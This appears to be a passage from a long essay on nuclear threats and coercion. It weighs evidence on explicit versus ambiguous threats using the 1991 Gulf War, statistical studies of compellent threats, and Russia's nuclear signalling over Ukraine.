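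They are probably right, although most of this evidence concerns why Khrushchev sent the missiles and how he bargained over them, rather than the moment when he gave up. Defenders of audience cost theory can also reasonably answer that leaders who work so hard to avoid binding themselves must fear the penalty for breaking their word. Kennedy's regret is an example of that fear, but the fear doesn't show that Khrushchev noticed the penalty.

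### The warnings to Iraq

When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, its leaders expected the United States to respond, possibly by force. The American nuclear arsenal did not stop them, and for months it did not get them to leave. In the war that followed, *calculated ambiguity* had the narrower purpose of stopping Saddam Hussein from using chemical and biological weapons.

On 9 January 1991, a week before the bombing began, Bush wrote to Saddam that the United States would not tolerate the use of chemical or biological weapons, the destruction of Kuwait's oil fields, or terrorism against the coalition. He warned that Americans would demand "the strongest possible response" and that Iraq would pay "a terrible price".

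James Baker, the secretary of state, met the Iraqi foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, in Geneva that day. Baker told him that if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons, Americans would demand vengeance. "We have the means to exact it," he said, adding that the war's aim would then become the removal of the Iraqi regime. Baker stated the threat to the regime outright but never mentioned nuclear weapons. He later wrote that he had deliberately left the impression that nuclear retaliation was possible. In 2010 he said only that the warning was "broad enough" to cover every type of American weapon, according to Trench Art's *Saddam Hussein Seriously Feared a U.S. Nuclear Strike During the Gulf War*.

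Some of the generals were less careful. Norman Schwarzkopf, whose proposal for an open nuclear threat the administration had rejected, told reporters on 30 January that "the rules of this campaign will probably change" if Saddam used weapons of mass destruction. Walter Boomer, who commanded the marines, promised "something worse, something terrible", and later admitted he had made it up. Vice President Dan Quayle made the opposite mistake when he said he couldn't imagine Bush choosing nuclear weapons, then quickly added that one never rules options out. Bush told the press on 5 February that he would leave the matter to "a very fuzzy interpretation".

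Bush had already privately rejected nuclear retaliation at Camp David on 24 December, when he and his advisers discussed what to do if Iraq used chemical weapons. He and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, saw no point in telling Iraq. They revealed the decision in their 1998 memoir. The defense secretary, Dick Cheney, still asked how many tactical nuclear weapons it would take to destroy a division of Iraq's Republican Guard, and the planners reportedly answered seventeen.

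### Why Iraq held back

Iraq never used its chemical or biological weapons in the war, and several Iraqis later said the American warnings were the reason. Wafiq al-Samarrai, who had run military intelligence, recalled telling Saddam that the Americans would answer with nuclear weapons. When United Nations inspectors forced Iraq to admit in 1995 that it had built biological warheads, Iraqi officials told the inspectors that Bush's letter had persuaded Iraq not to use the warheads.

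Sagan gives three reasons to be suspicious of this testimony:

- By 1995 Iraq wanted sympathy, especially from other Arab countries, and gained by presenting itself as the victim of nuclear threats.
- Saddam may have needed an explanation for his own commanders. Sparing Iraq a nuclear holocaust sounded better than fearing for his job.
- Iraq did two of the three things that Bush had said he would not tolerate. Saddam ordered terrorist attacks on American targets, and Iraqi troops set fire to the oil fields.

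The last reason is strongest against the letter, which made the same threat about all three acts. It is weaker against Baker's warning in Geneva, because Baker threatened to remove the regime only for using chemical or biological weapons, the one act of the three that Iraq did not commit. If a threat worked, then, it could have been this clear conventional one, and the nuclear hint may have added little or nothing.

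According to FAS, captured Iraqi officers all said that nobody had intended to use chemical weapons, and most thought Saddam had recognised that Bush's reaction would be unacceptable. They may have been guessing, since the CIA's *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004) concluded that Saddam dominated the regime so completely that its strategic intent was "his alone".

The war also tested the commitment trap, though Sagan's account doesn't discuss this. Iraq crossed two of Bush's red lines, and Bush did not respond with nuclear weapons. He cited the burning oil fields as a reason not to give Iraq more time to withdraw, so crossing that line had a conventional consequence. An oil fire is a much smaller provocation than a gas attack on American troops, and Bush was already fighting a war. Still, he doesn't seem to have felt that a hint obliged him to use nuclear weapons.

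### What the captured records added

US forces captured tapes and minutes of Saddam's private meetings after invading Iraq in 2003. These records show his thinking better than the later testimony does, because he had no foreign audience to impress in those meetings.

*Iraq versus the United States*, a book chapter based largely on these records, shows that Iraqi leaders took the nuclear danger seriously early on. In October 1990 a government committee studied what a 20-kiloton bomb, slightly more powerful than the one dropped on Hiroshima, would do to Baghdad. In December the authorities rehearsed evacuating a large suburb. Saddam's colleagues then complained that civil defence lessons were frightening people, and he agreed that nobody should explain to citizens what an atomic bomb would do.

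The most important remark came in November 1990, when Aziz warned that using chemical weapons would give the Americans "an excuse for a nuclear attack". He said this about two months before Bush's letter and Baker's warning, so neither can have given him the idea. But Iraq had already heard American hints. A draft speech for Saddam from 12 August discussed a comment, probably by Senator Sam Nunn, that the United States would not rule out tactical nuclear weapons if Iraq used chemical ones. The records show that the January warnings weren't necessary to create the fear, but they don't show that Iraqi leaders would have felt it without any American statements.

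In the Washington Institute's *Captured Documents* (2010), the historian David Palkki found that Saddam believed the United States might use nuclear weapons over Kuwait even if Iraq did not use its own unconventional weapons. Only the extra danger from using those weapons could deter him from doing so, so measuring the deterrent effect by his overall fear of a nuclear strike would exaggerate it.

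Palkki raised the same problem about the threat to the regime. Saddam thought Washington had been trying to overthrow him since the late 1970s, and a ruler who expects his enemies to remove him anyway gains less from restraint. Technical trouble doesn't explain Iraq's restraint either, because in January 1991 the head of the weapons programme told Saddam that the chemical and biological weapons were ready, and Iraq's missiles were soon hitting Israel and Saudi Arabia. Palkki concluded that deterrence had succeeded, but for several reasons.

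One of those reasons was that Saddam wanted to keep the weapons for later. Buch and Sagan (2013), in *Why Saddam never used chemical arms*, re-examined the question with the new evidence and found that he saw chemical weapons as "a final trump card" (quoted in *Iraq versus the United States*). He was holding them to deter an American or Israeli attack with unconventional weapons and to keep the coalition from marching on Baghdad. Consistent with this, he let commanders decide when to burn the oil wells, because smoke was useful against aircraft, but he seems to have kept control of the chemical weapons on the battlefield. He also set up a separate radio and telephone link, under a trusted bodyguard, for sending code words to the missile commander.

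According to this explanation, American nuclear weapons mattered a great deal but the wording of American threats mattered little, because Saddam knew without any nuclear hint that the United States could destroy Baghdad. However, Golov (2013), in *Deterrence in the Gulf War*, tested a range of explanations for why Iraq did not use such weapons against Israel and concluded that American and Israeli deterrence had played only a minimal part.

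Saddam's advisers had learned not to bring him bad news, so the records of their meetings may not show what they thought. But Aziz's November remark is hard to discount, because he was urging restraint on a ruler who was preparing for war.

### The price of admitting a bluff

By the end of the 1990s, Bush, Scowcroft and Baker had revealed in their memoirs that the nuclear hint of 1991 was empty. Sagan expects this to push later presidents who think they need a nuclear threat towards an explicit one, because repeating the 1991 hint would sound like another bluff.

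Suppose an adversary would gain 10 from a chemical attack and lose 100 in a nuclear strike, so it holds back only if it thinks the chance of a strike is above 10%. Before the memoirs, it might have put the chance at 15% after a hint like Baker's. Afterwards it might put the chance at 5%, and the hint would no longer deter it. Because of the earlier president's bluff, the next president could then need to name nuclear weapons openly to raise the adversary's estimate above 10%, and the survey evidence suggests that an open threat would be harder to abandon.

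The Iraqi records suggest that the damage may be smaller than this. On 2 October 1990 the Los Angeles Times reported that, according to American military officials, there were no plans to use nuclear weapons, even if Iraq attacked with chemical or biological ones. In November, Aziz still feared a nuclear attack. An adversary that doubts a reassurance published in the newspapers may also doubt that the next president will behave like the one described in the memoirs.

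American officials had drawn a different lesson from the war. In 1995 officers at Strategic Command cited it as a success for nuclear deterrence and a reason to keep plans for nuclear retaliation against chemical and biological attacks. The belief that the hint had worked also encouraged a blunter threat in November 1998. The unnamed official who threatened to "obliterate Iraq" justified it by saying that Saddam had heeded such warnings in 1991. Bush and Scowcroft's book had come out two months earlier, but nothing shows that the official had read it.

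## Statistical studies of many crises

Researchers cannot observe how the Gulf War would have gone without Baker's warning, but they can compare how different threats turned out across hundreds of disputes. Selection effects weaken this method. Leaders choose when to threaten and targets choose when to resist, so the threats in a dataset are not a representative sample of those that states could have made.

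### Why the recorded threats mislead

Datasets of threats can miss the cases where a threat would work best, because those may be the cases where it is least necessary. A weak country that fears its nuclear-armed neighbour may hand over a disputed island as soon as the neighbour shows an interest in it. No dataset of threats will include this case, because nobody made a threat. Leaders also tend to avoid threats they expect to fail, which removes many failures from the record.

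Suppose a state without nuclear weapons has 100 disputes, makes a threat in each and succeeds in 30. A nuclear-armed state has 100 similar disputes. In 40, the opponent gives way before hearing a threat. In 10, it gives way only when threatened, and in 50 it never gives way.

| | Non-nuclear state | Nuclear state that always threatens | Nuclear state that avoids most hopeless threats |
|---|---|---|---|
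| Opponents that yield before any threat | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Threats made | 100 | 60 | 20 |
| Threats that succeed | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Success rate of threats | 30% | 17% | 50% |
| Disputes won in total | 30 | 50 | 50 |

The nuclear state wins 50 disputes instead of 30, yet only 17% of its threats succeed if it threatens every opponent that has not already yielded. A researcher who looked only at threats would conclude that nuclear weapons were a handicap. If the state makes no threat in 40 of the 50 disputes it cannot win, its success rate rises to 50%, although it wins no more disputes than before.

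Comparisons of wording have the same problem. Suppose that naming nuclear weapons adds 20 percentage points to a threat's chance of success, but leaders hint in easy disputes and become explicit only in hard ones. If a hint works 70% of the time in an easy dispute and 10% of the time in a hard one, ambiguous threats will succeed 70% of the time and explicit ones only 30%. The bias could also favor explicit threats. Snyder and Diesing found that leaders who issue plain ultimatums have usually already decided to fight. Such threats might therefore succeed because of the leaders' determination and not the wording.

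Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, doubt that targets have made many unnoticed concessions because they feared a nuclear threat was coming. A target would do better to wait, since the threat might never come and the target could usually still give in if it did. Historians would also find it hard to miss an important concession made in advance, and Downes and Glaser know of no example. Historians could more easily overlook small concessions made out of general caution towards a nuclear power.

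### Demands by nuclear and non-nuclear states

The best-known evidence that nuclear weapons do little to help states coerce others comes from Sechser and Fuhrmann's *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013) and their later book. They used a dataset from Sechser's *Militarized Compellent Threats*. It covers 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which one or more states demanded a change in the status quo and threatened force to get it. Some demands came from several states at once, so there are 242 pairs of threatener and target. The threatener had nuclear weapons in 49 of them.

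*Standoffs* counts a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the threatener did not have to use force. By this standard, nuclear states succeeded 20% of the time and non-nuclear states 32%. Nuclear states that threatened non-nuclear targets did no better, succeeding 16% of the time.

Sechser and Fuhrmann then used a statistical model to allow for conventional strength, the stakes, past conflict between the two countries and shows of force during the crisis. They estimated the chance of success at 41% for a non-nuclear state and 29% for a nuclear one, but the difference was not statistically significant. The results were similar when they counted warheads, accepted partial compliance or left out the years before 1945. They concluded that nuclear weapons are useful for self-defence but give a state little extra leverage when it makes demands.

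They also checked for selection effects, since nuclear states might have failed more often because they chose harder disputes. If so, their demands should have concerned bigger issues, but 51% were about territory or a country's leadership, compared with 72% for non-nuclear states. Many of their failures involved demands that the target could have met without endangering itself, such as releasing the crew of the *Pueblo*, an American ship that North Korea seized in 1968. Nuclear weapons still made no significant difference in a model that estimated both the chance that a state would make a threat and the chance that the threat would succeed.

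These checks cannot remove the problem completely. Reviewing the book in *Roundtable XI-15*, a collection of reviews from the scholarly network H-Diplo, Kyle Beardsley pointed out that states also choose whether to acquire nuclear weapons. Ambitious states and states with dangerous neighbours are more likely to build them, and both may face unusually stubborn opponents.

Phil Arena raised a different objection on the blog Duck of Minerva, that stronger states may ask for more. In his hypothetical example, a war would give a strong state 80% of a disputed territory and a weak state 20%. Depending on how much it dreads war, each state's target would give up either another 10% of the territory to avoid it or only another 1%, with equal probability. If both states gamble on the larger concession, the strong one demands 90% and the weak one 30%. Each demand succeeds half the time, so comparing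 success rates would show no benefit from being strong.

Explicit nuclear threats could have a benefit that success rates don't measure. A leader who named nuclear weapons might be able to demand a province instead of a border post, yet succeed no more often than a leader who only hinted at them.

### The case for nuclear superiority

In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, Matthew Kroenig (2013) argued that a state with the larger arsenal would suffer less in a nuclear war and could therefore accept a greater risk of one. For example, in Schelling's contest of risk-taking, a state that valued the prize at 20 and the harm from a nuclear war at 1,000 would accept about a 2% risk of war. If a larger arsenal cut that harm to 500, the state would accept nearly 4%.

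Kroenig studied crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons and found that the side with more of them was more likely to win. A later chapter by Kroenig, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, reports that the side with more weapons was more than ten times as likely to win. The dataset has 52 entries, but each pair of opponents appears twice, once from each side, so a US victory over the Soviet Union is also entered as a Soviet defeat, which adds no independent evidence.

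Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013), in *Survivability not Superiority*, reran Kroenig's analysis and found that a faulty variable had sorted the 26 pairs into only 17 groups. Correcting this raised the *p*-value from about 0.003 to 0.039. A better adjustment for the small sample raised it to 0.072, above the usual 0.05 cut-off for statistical significance. At this stage, they had kept Kroenig's classification of every crisis.

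Some of those classifications were doubtful too. The dataset counted France as a nuclear participant in the Berlin crisis of 1961 but listed it as having no usable warheads. It classified India as superior to Pakistan, although estimates of their arsenals overlapped. Higgins and colleagues found that a secure second-strike capability was more consistently related to winning. They warned against drawing strong conclusions from so few crises.

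*Standoffs* questions whether such data measure coercion at all. Kroenig took the crises from the International Crisis Behavior project. About 85% of the observations in that dataset contain no coercive threat, according to a 2012 analysis by Downes and Sechser. The data record an American victory over the Soviet Union in the Congo in 1964, when American aircraft carried Belgian paratroopers to rescue hostages and Moscow complained, although neither superpower had demanded anything of the other. Studies using such data can also count the 1991 Gulf War as an American success, even though the ultimatum to leave Kuwait failed and the coalition had to fight.

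Kroenig (2013) replied by attacking Sechser's data, in which conventional strength doesn't seem to help either. Kroenig argued that if the results make weakness look like an asset, something must be wrong with the data. Arena's example suggests a less drastic explanation, that stronger states may make larger demands. But this possibility also counts against Kroenig's own study, which likewise measures whether states achieved their goals but not how much they asked for.

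One explanation for this stalemate, from *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019), is that nuclear crises work in different ways, so it is unsurprising that the answer changes with the choice of cases, models and coding. The argument over superiority has continued. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) argues that the theoretical foundations of superiority are incoherent and that primary sources often flatly contradict the historical evidence offered for it.

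The more serious limitation for comparing explicit and ambiguous threats is that both sides measured who had nuclear weapons, not what anyone said about them. Downes and Glaser examined 50 threats by nuclear states in Sechser's data and found that only six included a nuclear threat of any kind, in words or actions. In Kroenig's data, the proportion of cases with a nuclear threat was 17%. Most of the failures in *Standoffs* are therefore not evidence about nuclear threats, explicit or ambiguous. For example, South Africa did not mention its secret bombs when it told Botswana to stop helping rebels in 1985.

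### Treaties and stationed weapons

Fuhrmann and Sechser (2014), in *Signaling Alliance Commitments*, came closer to testing whether a nuclear power can commit itself with words. They compared how well two methods of commitment prevented attacks between 1950 and 2000. A nuclear state can tie its hands by promising in a public treaty to defend an ally, or sink costs by stationing nuclear weapons on the ally's soil.

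*To help allies, send security guarantees, not nuclear bombs* summarizes a study that identified 23 publicly known deployments of nuclear weapons abroad since 1945, including American weapons in Turkey and West Germany. Countries with a nuclear-armed ally were much safer than countries with non-nuclear allies, but the difference in attacks between countries that hosted nuclear weapons and those that didn't was statistically negligible. The two researchers concluded that security guarantees protected allies as well as deployments did.

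The superpowers may have sent nuclear weapons where the danger was greatest, and this selection could have hidden a benefit from the weapons. If deployments cut a country's yearly chance of attack from 4% to 2%, it would look no safer than a country that never hosted weapons and always had a 2% chance. Selection may also make the treaties look more effective than they are, because a nuclear power signs them with countries it cares about, and attackers might have avoided those countries even without a treaty.

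Kyungwon Suh studied Cold War alliances and found no evidence that a superpower's nuclear advantage over its rival protected its allies from military disputes. This finding and the result on stationed weapons suggest that the size and location of an arsenal matter less to an attacker than whether its owner has promised to fight.

The treaties specify which countries they protect but do not explicitly threaten nuclear retaliation. NATO's founding treaty obliges each member to take "such action as it deems necessary" if another is attacked, and does not mention nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann and Sechser's finding therefore supports a public commitment with a clear trigger and an unspecified response, much like Perry's warning. They did not compare such treaties with ones that promised nuclear retaliation.

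### Firm statements and democratic threats

Roseanne McManus (2014), in *Fighting words*, examined whether leaders get better outcomes in disputes when they make public statements of resolve, saying that their country is committed to its position and will not back down. McManus coded the statements of American presidents and found that firmer ones were associated with greater success in getting adversaries to back down.

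McManus (2017) adds in *Statements of Resolve* that adversaries consider whether a leader can follow through. Firm statements should be less effective when they come from a president whose army is busy elsewhere or whose legislature would block a war. A nuclear threat seems weak by this standard when the target can retaliate.

In an article from the same year, McManus compared the settings in which presidents speak, including speeches to the nation, exchanges with the press, and campaign events. In theory, the setting affects who hears a statement and how seriously an adversary takes it. A nuclear threat in a televised address should commit a president more than the same words at a rally, which adversaries may assume are meant for supporters.

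Firm statements could backfire by making it harder for the target's leader to give in. Matthew Gottfried and Robert Trager found signs of this in survey experiments. *War Public References and Survey Experiments* (2024), a commentary on their work, argues that audience costs are probably smaller in reality than in experiments, because people forget a leader's words or never hear them. That would limit the backlash in the target country, but it would also make it easier for the leader who made the threat to back down.

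Selection is a problem here too, since presidents may speak most firmly when they already intend to act or expect to win. A firm statement also need not be explicit. Perry was very firm when he promised an "absolutely overwhelming" response, but he did not specify the weapon. If McManus's result carries over to nuclear threats, it may support sounding determined more than naming nuclear weapons.

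Fearon's theory also implies that democracies should make more successful threats, because their leaders would suffer more for bluffing. Earlier statistical studies seemed to confirm this, but Downes and Sechser argued in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012) that those studies relied on datasets with few real threats. In one standard source, the Militarized Interstate Dispute data, barely 10% of disputes contain a real threat, and many of the rest concern incidents such as trespassing fishing boats. Downes and Sechser then used Sechser's own data on compellent threats from 1918 to 2001 and found no evidence that democracies succeeded more often than other states.

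This removes one piece of evidence for audience costs but doesn't disprove them. Democracies might use their extra credibility to demand more, as in Arena's example. Or targets may expect dictators to suffer as much for bluffing as elected leaders do, which is what Americans expected in a survey by Takei and colleagues.

### Ten nuclear threats, sorted by clarity

Downes and Glaser also compiled a list of compellent threats that really were nuclear and classified each by how explicit it was. The 2024 version of their study lists ten such threats since 1945. A revised version appeared in *Security Studies* as *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (2026).

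| Who threatened whom | Main nuclear signal | Success? |
|---|---|---|
| United States and Japan, 1945 | Truman's warning of more atomic bombs | Yes |
| Soviet Union and Britain and France, 1956 | Bulganin's letters about rockets | No |
| Soviet Union and the Western powers in Berlin, 1958 | Weapons tests, missiles in East Germany | No |
| Soviet Union and the Western powers in Berlin, 1961 | Weapons tests | No |
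| United States and Soviet Union, Cuba, 1962 | Nuclear alert | Yes |
| Soviet Union and China, June 1969 | Bombers practising attacks on nuclear sites | No |
| Soviet Union and China, August 1969 | Asking other governments about a nuclear strike | Yes |
| United States and Soviet Union and North Vietnam, 1969 | Nuclear alert | No |
| United States and Egypt, 1973 | Veiled written warning | No |
| India and Pakistan, 2001–02 | Missile movements and a missile test | No |

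Downes and Glaser classify the nuclear threats of 1945, 1956 and August 1969 as explicit and the other seven as implicit. Two of the three explicit threats succeeded, compared with one of the seven implicit ones. This is very weak evidence that explicit threats work better, because if three successes were distributed at random among ten threats, at least two would fall on the three explicit ones about 18% of the time.

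"Explicit" in this list also means roughly that the state expressed the threat in words instead of through its forces. Bulganin only asked Eden a question, and in August 1969 Soviet officials sounded out third countries. Neither said that a specific act would bring a nuclear response. Truman's warning comes closest, and he gave it when the United States had just destroyed Hiroshima and faced no nuclear retaliation.

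Researchers also disagree about which threats worked. *Standoffs* counts the Soviet demand over Suez as a success because Britain and France withdrew. Downes and Glaser count it as a failure because they think other pressures probably caused the withdrawal. Since there are only three explicit threats, counting Suez as a success would raise their success rate from 67% to 100%.

The American alert of October 1969 shows that a nuclear threat can be too ambiguous to obey. Richard Nixon wanted Moscow to press North Vietnam into a peace settlement, so he put nuclear forces on an alert meant to be visible to the Soviets but not to the American public. Because he did not clearly connect the alert to his demand, Soviet leaders had to guess its purpose and could hardly have complied.

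Downes and Glaser attribute the mixed record to selection. A target that expects a nuclear threat will usually back down early if it is weak or cares little about the dispute. The opponents that remain are well matched, so arsenals and interests no longer predict who will win, and the outcome depends on what the two sides signal during the crisis. If so, the wording of a threat could matter most in these crises. When a nuclear threat surprises the target, as it did Japan, the target has had no chance to back down beforehand, and a large nuclear advantage should help.

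Ten cases are far too few to separate the effect of wording from everything else. Even if researchers could assign threats at random, they would need about 80 explicit and 80 ambiguous ones to have a good chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 20% to 40%. Larger collections of nuclear statements exist, such as a 257-page German index, mentioned by Perkovich, of Russian statements and the reactions to them. But hundreds of statements from a single war can't each be counted as an independent test.

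The list also leaves out deterrent threats, although governments mostly use ambiguous nuclear threats to deter. Downes and Glaser name twenty important cases they excluded, and eleven were deterrent threats, including the American ones over Taiwan in the 1950s. A list of deterrent threats would be even harder to interpret, because a target that complies with a demand visibly changes its behavior, but when a target does nothing, a researcher has to work out whether it ever meant to act.

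## Russia's nuclear threats over Ukraine

Since invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia has made the longest modern series of nuclear threats, nearly all of them ambiguous. Western governments repeatedly had to decide whether to send troops, tanks and missiles, and those decisions give some idea of what the threats changed.

### From the invasion to the loss of Kherson

As his troops invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Vladimir Putin warned that Russia would respond immediately to anyone who interfered, with "consequences that you have never faced in your history". He did not say what would count as interference or what the consequences would be. Three days later he publicly ordered the forces that include Russia's nuclear weapons into a "special mode of combat duty". The US Defense Department cancelled a routine test of a long-range missile in case Moscow misread it, according to *Competition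 in Risk Taking* (2022).

Russia's nuclear threats soon eased. *One year of nuclear rhetoric and escalation management* (Horovitz and Arndt, 2023) calls February 2022 "the high-time of nuclear threat-making" and describes the threats losing momentum in April and Russia retreating to its official doctrine in May.

Putin became more threatening again when Russia began to lose ground. In September, Ukrainian troops routed the Russians in the Kharkiv region and pressed them hard around Kherson. On 21 September Putin announced a partial mobilisation and said that if anyone threatened Russia's territorial integrity, "we will certainly make use of all weapon systems available to us", adding, "This is not a bluff." Nine days later he declared four partly occupied Ukrainian regions to be Russian and said that the United States had set a precedent by dropping atomic bombs on Japan.

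The annexation extended Russia's existing nuclear threat to the annexed regions, because Moscow now regarded Ukrainian attempts to recover towns there as attacks on Russia. Ukrainian forces kept fighting and retook Lyman, a town in one of those regions, the day after the annexation. In October, Russian officials accused Ukraine of preparing a radiological "dirty bomb", and Western governments worried that this was a pretext for escalation.

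Putin then backed away, saying on 27 October that "we have never said anything proactively about Russia potentially using nuclear weapons" and claiming that Russia had only hinted in reply to Western leaders. Two weeks later his army withdrew from the city of Kherson, which he had annexed in September. If he had explicitly promised a nuclear strike if Ukraine entered Kherson, he would have had to carry it out or visibly break his word. Because he had spoken only of "all weapon systems", he could deny having made that promise. Snyder and Diesing thought that leaders wanted vague threats to give them this sort of escape.

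### One serious threat or 135

The broadcaster Voice of America counted 135 Russian nuclear threats between the invasion and 17 December 2024, about one every eight days. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American research institute, counted more than 200 in 2022 and 2023 alone, according to Schneider's *How Russian Coercion Diminished Deterrence Shifted Nuclear Balance*. But Perkovich considers only the threat of September and October 2022 serious.

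He reaches this judgement by looking at what leaders said, what their forces did and what intelligence agencies found. For words, he uses the four questions about the speaker, the demand, the losses and the urgency. He has five more for the movement of forces:

- Is the move secret?
- Is it exceptionally hard to detect?
- Is it rare?
- Does it involve nuclear weapons?
- Does it fit an attack better than an effort to protect the forces?

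The more often the answer is yes, the greater the danger. Perkovich worries most about hidden moves, even though a threat that nobody notices cannot frighten anyone, because he wants to know how close a state is to firing. A government that only wants to scare its opponent will let the opponent see its missiles move, while one that means to launch them has good reason to hide them.

Perkovich used this method to classify the alert of 27 February as an allusion accompanied by a gesture, and the threat of that autumn as urgent.

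| | 27 February 2022 | September–October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Who spoke | Putin | Putin |
| Demand | Do not interfere | Do not threaten Russian territory |
| Russia's position | Its army was advancing | Its lines were failing, on land it was about to annex or had just annexed |
| Need to act at once | None | Possible, if the lines collapsed |
| Intelligence | No sign of preparations | Intercepts that alarmed Washington |

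Perkovich notes that nearly every time the media reported a Russian nuclear threat, officials from the United States, Britain, France or NATO said they had seen no preparations to use nuclear weapons. Autumn 2022 was the exception, but outsiders cannot check it because governments have not published what they saw. Perkovich has heard only vague allusions to activity that might have involved short-range nuclear weapons, and he assumes in his chart for that autumn that such activity took place.

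He also applies a strict standard, calling a threat credible only if physical preparations back it up. This makes sense for an official who has to judge whether a strike is coming, but it is less useful for judging whether the statements influenced anyone, since a threat without such preparations can still frighten legislators.

*Documentation Nuclear Escalation Dynamics*, by Horovitz and Smetana, describes a dataset of more than 400 Russian and Western nuclear signals from autumn 2021 to January 2025. It separates conditional threats ("if you do this, we will do that") from warnings that the war might get out of control, in which the speaker expresses no intention to use nuclear weapons. Most of the Russian signals were warnings about the risk of escalation, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *Chronological tracing of nuclear signalling between Russia and NATO during Ukraine war*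 (2025).

Horovitz and Smetana compare Russian warnings that events may spiral out of control to Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance", but a spokeswoman giving such a warning to reporters does not make an accident more likely.

The researchers also classify Putin's warning of 24 February about "consequences" as a conditional threat, although that sentence did not mention nuclear weapons. They acknowledge that such coding is subjective, that the collection is not exhaustive, and that it leaves out private messages unless journalists later revealed them.

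### The 50% estimate

That autumn the US intelligence community secretly told President Biden that there was up to a 50% chance Russia would use nuclear weapons against Ukrainian targets if its lines failed dramatically and its control of Crimea was in doubt. The estimate drew on Putin's speech, the military situation and intercepted Russian military communications, Perkovich reports.

People often quote the 50% without saying that it applied only if Russian lines collapsed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the lines had a 10% chance of collapsing that winter and that Russia would not use nuclear weapons otherwise. The overall chance of nuclear use was then at most 5%. If sending Ukraine a new missile raised the chance of a collapse to 14%, the overall chance would rise by two percentage points, to 7%. An American president who rated the harm from a nuclear strike at 1,000 would send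 the missile only if its benefit was worth more than 20 on the same scale. A president could therefore believe the threat completely and still send many weapons.

The condition was never met. Russian forces withdrew from Kherson across the Dnipro without a general collapse, and Ukraine did not come close to retaking Crimea. The fact that Putin used no nuclear weapons is therefore weak evidence that the estimate was too high.

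The episode shows that an ambiguous threat can be highly credible, but not that its wording made it credible. Putin's speech coincided with a rout of Russian forces and with alarming intercepts of Russian communications. The intercepts were probably more persuasive than the speech because the Russians presumably did not mean the Americans to hear them. Jervis would have called them indices, which are harder to fake than a speech. The Estonia experiment had a similar problem, since respondents read about a confirmed launch order along with the explicit threat.

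### Warnings to Moscow

Western leaders answered with ambiguous threats of their own. In a New York Times article of 31 May 2022, Biden wrote that any use of nuclear weapons in Ukraine would bring "severe consequences". On 25 September, four days after Putin's speech, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, publicly promised "catastrophic consequences" and said the administration had described them to Moscow in more detail in private. In November the director of the CIA, William Burns, met the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service in Ankara to repeat the warning.

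This follows Perry's formula of a clear trigger and an unspecified response, but the administration also gave Moscow a more explicit version in private. That told the Russians more without committing Biden in front of American voters. The administration also avoided any hint that the response might be nuclear. Perkovich points out that senior US officials did not even say that all options were on the table. They threatened sanctions, isolation and, more vaguely, conventional attack, and they called Russian nuclear talk irresponsible. In November 2022 the leaders of the G20, which includes Russia, China and India, declared the use or threat of nuclear weapons "inadmissible".

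Sagan had recommended in 2000 that the United States threaten only conventional retaliation, and that officials say so loudly and clearly. Some Europeans were clearer than Washington. Josep Borrell, the European Union's foreign policy chief, said in October 2022 that a nuclear attack on Ukraine would draw a military response so powerful that the Russian army would be "annihilated". The day before, President Emmanuel Macron had said that such an attack would not affect France's vital interests, which implied that France would not respond with nuclear weapons.

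It is unclear whether these warnings explain Russia's restraint. In the book review *Nuclear Deterrence After Ukraine Review*, Chyba (2025) counts the non-use of nuclear weapons among the successes of the Western response, at least for now. Putin and other officials mentioned several times the condemnation that Russia would face if it used them. But they did so to explain why Russia was not threatening anyone, so they had reason to say it whether or not it had influenced them. Putin may also have seen little to gain. Alexander Gabuev of the Carnegie Russia Eurasia Center argues that short-range nuclear weapons have limited military value on a battlefield where the troops are so spread out.

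The United States sent another private warning in August 2026, when the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, travelled to Moscow to tell Russian officials not to attack NATO countries. Meduza's *Politico, WSJ* (2026) reports that the warning concerned the Baltic states in particular. American intelligence agencies had concluded that Putin might test NATO with a limited assault in the next few years. Ratcliffe met intelligence officials but not Putin, who received a briefing on the talks, according to Xinhua's *CIA chief warns Russia against attacking NATO during Moscow visit* (2026). The press soon reported what Ratcliffe had warned Russia not to do, but not what punishment he threatened, if he named one. Donald Trump called the trip "semi-routine", which can't have strengthened the warning.

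### The doctrine of 2024 and later threats

After 2022, Russia relied more on policy changes. In February 2023, Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. He then announced that Russia would station short-range nuclear weapons in Belarus. The Russian and Belarusian governments say it has done so, according to Ukrainian Prism's *Putin and Lukashenko’s Nuclear Blackmail*.

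Russia's nuclear doctrine of November 2024 is the clearest text in the series. The 2020 version allowed nuclear use against a conventional attack that threatened the state's existence. The new one lowered the threshold to a "critical threat" and lengthened the list of triggers.

Putin had described the changes to Russia's nuclear doctrine in September 2024, while Ukraine was asking for permission to fire Western missiles deep into Russia. Biden agreed in mid-November. Putin signed the doctrine on 19 November, and that day Ukraine fired American ATACMS missiles, with a range of up to 300 kilometres, into the Russian region of Bryansk. Two days later Russia hit the Ukrainian city of Dnipro with a new missile, the Oreshnik, which can carry nuclear warheads but did not in this strike.

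Russia's more explicit wording immediately failed to stop the act it seemed meant to prevent. But the doctrine is only a partial test of an explicit threat, because it does not promise a nuclear response.

In June 2025, Ukraine's security services attacked Russian air bases with drones hidden in cargo trucks and hit part of the strategic bomber force. Those bombers can carry nuclear weapons, and Russia's doctrine says it could use nuclear weapons if an attack on military sites would disrupt its nuclear response. Russia did not use nuclear weapons in response.

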